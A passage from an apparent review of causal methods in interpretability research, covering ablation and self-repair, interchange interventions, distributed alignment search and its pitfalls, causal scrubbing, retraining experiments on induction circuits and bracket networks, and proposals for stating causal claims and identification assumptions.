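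Researchers have also used cross-ablation to follow up correlations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of features that tend to be active together. In most cases, removing the groups for facts about countries left accuracy on other questions at or near 100%. But removing the groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as little as 62–73%. The correlations were useful for finding candidate groups, but some of these groups were not specific to their task.

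### Compensation after ablation

A component can matter even if removing it has little effect, because other components may take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution.

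Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5. The self-repair, or the amount later parts of the network restored, is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, although it was usually incomplete.

In a cross-ablation, backup components can hide a shared component. The network might use the same neuron for beagles and terriers but have a backup only for beagles, so that ablating the neuron seems to affect only terriers. One control is to hold all later components at their values from the normal run while ablating the neuron, which isolates its direct contribution. This also blocks the neuron's real effects through later components, so the experimenter should report results with and without this control. Another control is to ablate the suspected backup together with the neuron.

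### Interchange interventions

Even a perfect cross-ablation shows only that the model needs a component for both inputs. The component may have a different function for each. An interchange intervention tests this by copying an internal state from one run, the source, into another, the base. It is a form of activation patching in which the researcher first proposes a variable that the state represents and predicts how changing that variable should change the answer.

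Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers using a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use this example:

- The base is 27 + 64. The carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
- The source is 18 + 11. The carry is 0 and the answer is 29.

If the researcher copies only the carry from the source into the base, the answer should be 81, because the tens digits still add up to 8 and the last digit is still 1, but there is no longer a carry. If the model still answers 91, the copied state doesn't control the carry. If it answers 29, the researcher has copied the whole answer, so the result provides no evidence about a carry variable.

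To test whether two kinds of input share the variable, the researcher takes the source from one kind and the base from the other. For example, the source could be "eighteen plus eleven" in words and the base 27 + 64 in digits. An answer of 81 would suggest that the model represents the carry in the same way for both. If copying works from digits to digits and from words to words, but not between digits and words, the model probably keeps two carry variables or encodes one variable in two ways.

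The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. It needs a control in which the source and base have the same carry. For example, if the source is 38 + 25 and the base is 27 + 64, the answer should stay at 91. If the answer often changes in such pairs, the copied state contains something besides the carry.

### Patched states outside the normal range

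Copying part of one state into another can produce a combination that the network would never produce itself. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active. On natural inputs of class A, only the first or second neuron is active. The researchers took a state from class B and added the average difference between the two classes. The answer changed to A, but only because the third neuron became active, which never happens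 on a natural input. Someone who saw only the answer would think they had found how the network recognises class A.

As a control, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point in the region between the natural class-A states. In their example, the effect then disappears. But the nearest point is halfway between the two natural class-A states, and the network doesn't assign that point to class A either. So a missing effect after this correction doesn't prove that the original patch was misleading.

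It also helps to report how unusual the patched states are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a state when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold, which is 2 by default. This distance measures how far the state is from the average natural state, relative to the natural variation in each direction. But if natural states follow a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about 10, so the default would flag it. A safer threshold would be based on the distances of natural states that the experimenter has set aside.

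An unusual state created by a patch isn't always a problem, because later layers may ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues argue that whether it is harmful depends on the claim being tested. The patch may show which answer a direction can produce without showing how the network normally produces that answer.

### Distributed alignment search

Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction in activation space that works as the variable should. The network's own weights stay fixed. If **b** is the state in the base run, **s** is the state in the source run and **a** is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

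**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**.

Patching along a direction **a** replaces the base's value along **a** with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to **a** unchanged. The researcher adjusts **a** until patching produces the predicted answers on one class of inputs, then tests the same direction on another class. If it works there too, and much better than on unrelated tasks, the two classes probably share the variable. If it works only on the first class, that is evidence against a shared variable, at least at that location.

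*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this test to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it, which leaves a gap after the verb. "It was the boy that the man liked" has a similar gap. Linguists have long thought that these constructions share an underlying structure.

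The researchers studied seven of these constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They built pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a gap. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, but after "I know that the man liked", it needs an object such as "him". They learned directions from six constructions and tested them on the seventh, using 400 sentences for each construction in the smallest model. The score measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far patching moves the model from the base's continuation towards the source's.

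They also varied whether the missing object was a person or a thing, as in "who" and "what". Adding up the coefficients of their statistical model for the smallest network gives these typical scores:

| Test sentences | Patch at "the" | Patch at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Same constructions as in training, same type of object | 3.97 | 11.55 |
| New construction, same type of object | 2.45 | 10.83 |
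| Same constructions as in training, other type of object | 2.55 | 7.09 |
| New construction, other type of object | 1.83 | 6.77 |

A direction kept about 60% of its score at the word "the" when tested on a construction that wasn't used to find it. It kept more than 90% at the verb, where switching between people and things mattered more than switching constructions. The model therefore seems to use the same variable across constructions, but the directions also depend on the difference between people and things, which the usual linguistic account of these gaps leaves out.

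Two controls make this more convincing. One was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that either need an object or don't, so the possible continuations were the same as in the main experiment. In single-clause sentences, the filler-gap constructions scored significantly higher than both controls at every position, so the directions weren't simply making a full stop more likely in any sentence.

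The test can also detect asymmetry, unlike a covariance, which is the same whichever input comes first. A direction learned on construction A may work better on B than one learned on B works on A. Boguraev and colleagues found that common constructions tended to be better sources of transfer and rare ones better recipients. They suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. Relative clauses were an exception, since they were the most common construction in the English sample the researchers checked, but directions learned on them transferred poorly, perhaps because they have little in common with the rarer constructions.

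Transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences was much weaker. A claim that the model has one filler-gap mechanism would therefore be too broad, even for the sentences in this study.

### Dormant pathways

DAS searches for any direction that changes the answer in the right way, and it can succeed with a direction the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units,

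*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. We would expect the same output if the direction carried the input. But the patch produced it by using the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to change the second unit, which then changed the output. The third unit, which normally passes the input to the output, stayed the same.

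They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Other researchers had already worked out much of the circuit, including the components that pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that represents this order, once in a block of neurons that contributes little to the circuit and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that later computations can't read:

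| Patch | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the block of neurons, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect, as one would expect if the patch had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it weakened the answer considerably, which is another warning sign.

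Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that in their small network, rotating the coordinates turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the input. They argued that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as neurons and the residual stream. Removing the disconnected part is therefore a useful check, but a large drop is a reason to investigate further and doesn't settle whether the direction is real.

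Boguraev and colleagues patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think this problem is less likely. But related problems can still occur there.

### Alignment maps that fit too much

In causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, a network implements an algorithm if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Geiger (2025) uses this theory to describe activation patching, DAS and many other methods in the same terms. To apply it, researchers need an alignment map. This invertible function expresses the network's state in new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. DAS usually restricts the map to rotations.

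Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and, for each possible answer, has a state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input and select a state that gives the required answer, so the map makes the test succeed regardless of how the network solves the task.

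In practice too, flexible maps reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John, using Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. But when the researchers tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The accuracy of maps limited to rotations and reflections followed the model's real ability more closely, and was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

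These results suggest three controls: using the simplest map that works, repeating the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, and testing on names, numbers or objects that weren't used to fit the map, not just on new pairs of familiar names.

*Parasite Features*, the later paper that uses the carry example, shows that simple maps can mislead too. It uses an invented grammar rule, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is plural. A linear map joined the two, so that patching in a feminine subject made a plural verb more likely. Even maps restricted to rotations had some effect.

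The same thing seems to have happened with carrying in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. Searching with rotations didn't reveal a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a direction that changed the tens digit as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional space the map had used. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas it averaged 99.12% after they deleted random two-dimensional spaces. The model can evidently add without this space, although other parts of the model could be compensating for some of the damage. They could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which an ordinary carry would never do.

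They also propose comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the answer. These were at right angles in the two misleading cases, but could line up for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model actually uses the variable.

A direction that transfers from one class of inputs to another could still have this problem if both classes contain the same pair of unrelated directions. The comparison with unrelated tasks makes this less likely for the filler-gap constructions. A more direct test would be to delete the learned direction and see whether the model gets worse at the construction that wasn't used to find it.

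### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change one variable and leave the rest of the network alone. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, by replacing every state that the explanation treats as interchangeable. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* and applied it to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

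For the carry hypothesis, the procedure would be:

1. State which part of the network holds the carry, which parts hold the other digits, and which parts don't matter.
2. For each problem, replace the carry state with one from a random problem that has the same carry.
3. Replace the states of the parts that supposedly don't matter with states from random problems.
4. Measure the average loss on the correct answers.

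If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should do much harm. A common measure is the fraction of performance that survives,

(*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_original),

where *L*_random is the loss when the experimenter replaces all the states without regard to the hypothesis. If the original loss is 0.2, the scrubbed loss 0.6 and the random loss 2.2, the result is 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

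To test whether sums written in digits and sums written in words share a carry state, the experimenter would replace the carry state in one kind of sum with one from the other kind. Suppose that swaps within each kind preserve 90% of performance. If swaps between the kinds preserve 85%, the two kinds probably share the carry state. If they preserve only 20%, the states aren't interchangeable. If swaps within each kind fail, the carry hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, and swaps between the kinds can't test whether they share a carry state.

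Scrubbing should also expose a misleading direction like the one in Llama. If the model's real carry signal lies elsewhere in its state, the hypothesis is wrong to treat that part of the state as unimportant. Replacing that part with states from random problems would then make many answers wrong, even though patching the misleading direction changes answers exactly as predicted.

A vague hypothesis can easily get a high score. For example, a hypothesis that claims only that the carry state depends on the entire problem allows no replacements for it, so this part of the test can't fail. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that allow about the same amount of replacement. The experimenter should also compare losses problem by problem, because a wrong replacement can raise the loss on some problems and lower it on others, and these errors can cancel in the average. Scrubbing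 also combines states from many different runs, which makes unusual combinations more likely than in a single patch. A low score may therefore mean that the combination disrupted the network, even if the hypothesis is correct. To check for this, the experimenter can make the same number of replacements using only states from problems with the same digits in different wording, and see whether performance still falls.

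## Testing a hypothesis by changing the training data

Ablation and patching act on a trained network. A researcher can also use a table of correlations to choose a change to the training data, retrain the network from scratch, and check whether its internal structure changes as predicted. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) did this with a small language model and networks that classify strings of brackets.

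### From the matrix to the data weights

They start from the susceptibility matrix, χ. Each row belongs to a measurement of the network's structure, such as how much the loss rises on average when only one attention head's weights vary. Each column belongs to a piece of training data, such as a token in its context. The entry χᵢₖ is the susceptibility of measurement *i* to data *k*, or the rate at which the measurement changes as the data get more weight in training. For small changes the effects add up, so apart from a constant factor,

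dμ = χ d*h*,

where d*h* lists the changes in the data weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements.

To use the equation in reverse, a researcher chooses the wanted dμ and solves for d*h*. With 16 attention heads and thousands of tokens, there are many solutions, and Wang and Murfet take the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. Any part of d*h* that χ turns into zero makes the reweighting larger without affecting the measurements, so the smallest solution has no such part. It must then be a combination of the rows of χ, which means that d*h* = χᵀ*a* for some list of numbers *a*. Substituting this into the equation gives χχᵀ*a* = dμ, and therefore

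d*h* = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ.

The matrix in front of dμ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. (This formula requires that no row is a combination of the others, but the pseudo-inverse also exists when one is.)

Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of text, and χ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). To raise the first head's measurement by 0.3 and leave the second head's unchanged, the rule gives d*h* = (0.2, −0.1). The first measurement changes by 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the second by 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0. The weight on the second kind of text has to decrease because increasing the weight on the first kind also raises the second head's measurement.

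This matrix has an ordinary inverse, so there is only one solution. If the rows were (2, 2) and (1, 1), the two kinds of text would have identical effects and only their total weight would matter. Raising the measurements by 0.2 and 0.1 would then require raising the total by 0.1, and the pseudo-inverse would add 0.05 to each weight. No reweighting could raise the first measurement without changing the second.

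The first matrix also has two principal directions. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises both measurements by 0.3, so this direction has a strength of 3. Moving 0.1 of weight from the second kind of text to the first raises one measurement by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so this direction has a strength of 1. To get a desired change along one of these directions, the rule divides that change by the direction's strength and moves the data weights by the result along the matching direction. Weak directions therefore need large reweightings, and a small error in estimating a weak direction can make the answer badly wrong.

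### Speeding up and preventing an induction circuit

In an induction circuit, an attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token and makes the attended token more likely to come next, which continues the repeated sequence.

Baker and colleagues had found that, in a language model with 3 million parameters, the second principal direction of the susceptibilities separated the induction circuit from the other heads. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase have strongly negative values in this direction. Wang and Murfet used the same model and predicted that giving these tokens more weight in training would make the circuit form sooner, and that giving them less would delay or prevent it.

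Wang and Murfet gave tokens with a value below −2 a weight of *a*, which they set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with a value above 0 kept their weight of 1, and the weights in between varied linearly. With *a* = 4, for example, a token with a value of −1 counted 2.5 times. This applies only half of the rule, which would also change the weights of tokens with positive values, in the opposite direction.

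They trained four networks for each setting, 16 in total. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model, so they computed them for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text. They then trained on this text repeatedly until about step 20,000, well after the circuit normally forms.

They measured the circuit with two scores based on attention. The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention, in a repeated sequence, that goes to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The previous-token score is the share that goes to the token just before the current one. Both scores are independent of the susceptibilities that had suggested the experiment.

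With *a* = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With *a* = 2 and *a* = 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The networks with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with *a* = 4 often had three. The previous-token scores followed a similar pattern.

Wang and Murfet also recomputed the susceptibilities for one network of each kind. The second direction explained 2.96% of the variance with ordinary weights and 0.98% with *a* = 0, as expected if the circuit was missing. But it explained 2.88% with *a* = 2 and 2.16% with *a* = 4, so this measure did not detect the stronger circuits.

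The intervention had side effects. In the network with *a* = 0, the heads' susceptibilities to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. That network also had the highest loss of the four on ordinary text, which is unsurprising because repeated phrases are common there.

In two simpler tests, they used a UMAP plot of the susceptibilities to choose the change to the training data. Long runs of spaces formed a fin-shaped group in the original model's plot. After they shortened these runs to single spaces and retrained, the fin lost its shape. Lengthening runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin of brackets. These tests are weaker because they used the same kind of plot both to choose the change and to measure its result.

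### Two rules for brackets

The second experiment uses a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A network reads a string of brackets and answers true or false. Two rules fit its training data perfectly:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal and, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

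The string (()) satisfies both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule, and ((() satisfies neither. The string )( satisfies only the equal-count rule. The training data contain no strings of this last kind, so researchers can use them after training to find out which rule a network learned. They score the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that follows it scores 1 and a network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0.

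Li and colleagues trained 270 networks and found that most of them clearly followed one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned nesting. With two or three layers, the outcome depended on the random seed and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

To influence this choice, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings around a trained network shrinks as one tolerates a smaller rise in loss, ε. In the simplest case,

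*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If the loss rises by *u*² + *v*², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If it rises by (*u* + *v*)², they form a strip whose area, within a fixed region, is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Halving ε halves the disc's area but reduces the strip's by only about 29%. A lower coefficient means the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much, and singular learning theory treats such a solution as simpler.

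Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the weights with the same kind of sampler as the loss kernel's and measuring how much the average training loss rises:

λ̂ = *n*β (E[*L*(*w*)] − *L*(*w*\*)).

For a Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the probability of ending up near a solution with loss *L* and learning coefficient *λ* is roughly proportional to exp(−*nL*) × *n*^(−*λ*). When two rules fit the data equally well, the first factor cancels and the rule with the lower coefficient is more probable. With 1,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 0.5, the odds in its favor are about 32 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. Wang and Murfet therefore hypothesize that raising the coefficient of an unwanted rule should make it rarer, if ordinary training behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

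The approach also relies on the loss having a complicated shape. Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss is exactly quadratic around a single best setting of the weights, λ is half the number of weights and, to a first approximation, does not change when the data changes.

### Choosing the strings and retraining

The matrix for this experiment has two rows, which give the effect of each training string on the coefficient of each rule. To favour nesting, its coefficient should fall by some amount δ and the equal-count coefficient should rise by δ. If the two rows have the same length as vectors, the pseudo-inverse gives each string a change in weight proportional to

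χ(equal count) − χ(nesting).

Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 1,024 random training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the averages for the three networks with the highest nesting scores and the three with the lowest. These averages differed widely for two recognisable kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))). "Almost equal" strings have numbers of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones.

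Wang and Murfet chose the strings partly by judgement. Some properly nested strings had equally large gaps in favour of "almost equal", but the researchers could not see what these had in common, so they used strings they could describe and generate.

The original training set had 200,000 strings, and the correct answer was false for half of them. For the first new set, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the second, they removed a larger number of false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each of the three sets, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

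| Training set | Expected effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Average nesting score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for equal count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Higher for equal count | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the almost nested set learned the equal-count rule. The average score only approximates the share of networks that learned nesting, because some networks fall between the two rules. By this rough measure, the share fell from about three in ten to none with the first set and rose to about half with the second.

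In the first result, training on strings that narrowly fail to be nested made nesting disappear. This is impressive because one could easily have guessed that such strings would help a network learn to check nesting.

The almost equal strings shifted the networks in the intended direction, but they did so by making the nesting rule simpler, when they were supposed to make the equal-count rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for an equation about infinitesimal changes. That seems likely, since copies of one kind of string make up most of the false examples. A successful retraining result therefore can't by itself confirm the numbers in the matrix.

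### An equally strong, unrelated reweighting

Both experiments used a table of covariances to choose an intervention, and the networks changed in the predicted direction. Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test than finding the same correlations in new data. The results support a training-effect claim about a network's internal structure, whereas the retraining tests of influence functions measured only losses. But a large change to the data can alter training in many ways, whether or not the table correctly identified which data to change.

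The control would be an equally strong reweighting unrelated to the table. For the language model, a researcher could shuffle the same set of weights among the tokens, so that just as many tokens have a weight of 0 or 4, and train another four networks. A stricter control would shuffle the weights only among tokens with similar frequency and loss. For the brackets, the researcher could duplicate random false strings instead of almost nested ones.

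Wang and Murfet report no such control. They compare their modified networks only with networks trained on unmodified data.

The bracket experiment partly addresses this problem. Both new training sets contain many copies of false strings whose counts differ by two, but they pushed the networks in opposite directions, so repetition alone can't explain both results. The opposite effects in the language model are less reassuring, because the selected tokens had less weight in one condition and more in the others. If the total weight of the data matters, this might have slowed down or sped up learning in general.

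Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar control in a model with a billion weights. They ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context, which was 31.7% of all tokens. For comparison, they trained another model while ignoring the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, they tested how well each model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens:

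| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% |
| Repeated pairs ignored | 13.3% |

So ignoring nearly a third of the tokens does not in itself prevent copying. This makes it less likely that Wang and Murfet's circuit failed to form merely because they removed a lot of data. The control doesn't cover the experiments in which they gave tokens extra weight.

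Şahin and colleagues suppressed the circuit using a simple rule about repeated pairs, without any map and with almost no downside, so it is also unclear what the susceptibilities added. Showing that the map is useful here would require comparing the two methods of choosing tokens, with the same number of tokens for each.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closer to such a comparison. Working independently of Wang and Murfet, they used influence functions in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each training sequence affected one induction head's contribution to copying, counting only the head's own weights. In the smallest model, they scored about a million sequences from the period when the circuit forms, then deleted or duplicated the top 100,000.

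Deleting the sequences chosen by influence delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating those sequences made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random sequences had little effect. The researchers also tried adding other sequences that matched the chosen ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and type of source. The sequences chosen by influence still had the largest effect, so the influence scores captured more than simple repetition.

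In these models, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated the sequences. In Wang and Murfet's experiment, the circuit was still almost absent when training ended. The difference may be due to how much data each group removed. Chen and colleagues deleted about a tenth of the sequences in the period they studied, which left plenty of repetition in the rest.

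This supports the general idea of choosing training data to change a circuit, but it doesn't replicate the pseudo-inverse rule. No other group seems to have repeated either of Wang and Murfet's experiments. Both authors also helped develop susceptibilities, and their networks were tiny by current standards.

### Other routes, and the finished network

Even with a good control, the data may affect a circuit indirectly. More repetition could strengthen the heads that mark each token with the previous one, which would then make it easier for induction heads to form. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such effects. Wang and Murfet's results are also consistent with an indirect effect, since the scores for both kinds of head changed.

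The same problem arises when a researcher uses retraining to link a circuit to an ability. Chen and colleagues found that when induction heads formed earlier or later in training, so did in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the loss late in a text with the loss near the start. They call the result direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they allow for hidden confounders. Repetitive training data could have improved the heads and in-context learning separately.

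Şahin and colleagues found that a similar loss measure mostly reflects copying. They also tested their models on 34 tasks that usually can't be solved by copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing examples for other countries. The model trained without repeated pairs averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the model trained without repeated pairs did better, averaging 22.1% compared with 15.1%. Learning a task from examples evidently doesn't require a strong induction circuit.

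Retraining also produces a new network, so it can't establish what a component does in the original one. If removing certain photographs from the training set stopped a dog-head neuron from forming, that would show the photographs matter for the neuron's development, but the original network might still recognise the beagle without using that neuron.

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that a head copies tokens. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the highest scores in each model. In the model trained without repeated pairs, six of them attended to the right place but made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues therefore also switched off their induction head at various points in training and measured how much the correct token's score fell. The fall closely tracked the head's prefix-matching score, which is good evidence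 that this head did copy tokens.

Wang and Murfet report no ablations. The risk of naming the wrong component is higher in the bracket networks. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the heads helped predict which rule a network would follow. But when they ablated the heads, they found that some types suppress the nesting rule. The susceptibilities in the bracket experiment were for whole networks, so they don't indicate which head to ablate.

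## What a causal claim has to state

Switching off a neuron, patching an internal state and retraining a network support different causal claims, but researchers often describe all three results in the same words. If switching off a neuron raises the loss on photographs of dogs, researchers might conclude that the neuron "represents" dogs, or that it belongs to "the" dog circuit. In 2026, several papers proposed that authors state exactly what they measured and the assumptions their conclusion depends on. Other researchers think that much useful work doesn't need a claim about mechanisms.

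### What was measured, and what remains possible

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question
- the class of interventions they would need to measure it
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations their evidence can't separate

They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal which is which, but bringing a magnet near them does. The explanations that remain possible therefore depend on which tests the researcher has tried.

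For the loss kernel, the estimand is the covariance of the losses on two inputs under the probe distribution. The intervention is a random disturbance of all the weights at once, with stated values of β and γ. The equivalence class is large because a shared component, coupled weights and a shared wrong answer can all produce the same covariance.

Joshi and colleagues use their main example, a language model that refuses harmful requests, to go through the three kinds of causal question. If a researcher can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the answer.

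If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested. They would need more evidence to claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a single prompt that got a harmful response. The answer applies to that run of the model. Extending it to other prompts requires a causal model that covers them too.

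Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each claim and each method as associational, interventional or counterfactual. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of evidence than the method provides.

This percentage is fairly uncertain. When Opus rated the same claims again with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were, falling short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The percentage also depends heavily on how the study classifies individual verbs. It treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, so a paper that trains a simple classifier on activations and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept gets the largest possible mismatch. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other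 authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, and by that standard the same paper has no mismatch. They say they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that the result doesn't make the underlying findings unreliable.

### Validation and identification

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out a causal claim from its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification" and that researchers often report a good score where they should state such an assumption.

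A large patching effect shows that the patch changed the output. To conclude that the network normally works this way, a researcher also has to assume that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway, which is known to happen. An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may spread the relevant information over more neurons than the researcher removed.

WordNet lift is a validation score. It shows that photographs with correlated losses tend to have related labels. To conclude that the network has a component for dogs, we must also assume that nothing else would produce the same grouping.

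Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed their assumptions, and four didn't state any. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating their assumptions, and three more did this to some extent. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

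Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. That result was almost guaranteed, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one.

The coders also disagreed a lot. They gave the same rating for how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, compared with about 42% expected by chance. They agreed on whether a validation score stood in for an assumption in 77% of cases, compared with about 60% expected by chance. The number of papers with this problem is 19 or 26, depending on how one resolves the disagreements.

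The ten papers are better evidence because the coding covered their main text. But Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and only one person coded them, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and say their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, because a causal claim that doesn't disclose its assumptions would be incomplete even if most papers disclosed theirs.

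They propose that authors do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

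For the claim that beagles and terriers both depend on the dog-head neuron, the list of assumptions might include that ablation doesn't push later layers into states they never normally reach. The researcher could test this by replacing the neuron's activation with values from other photographs instead of zero. If only setting it to zero does harm, the claim would cover only that kind of ablation.

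Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. Their own coders disagreed with each other, which suggests that this will be difficult.

### A control for the variable itself

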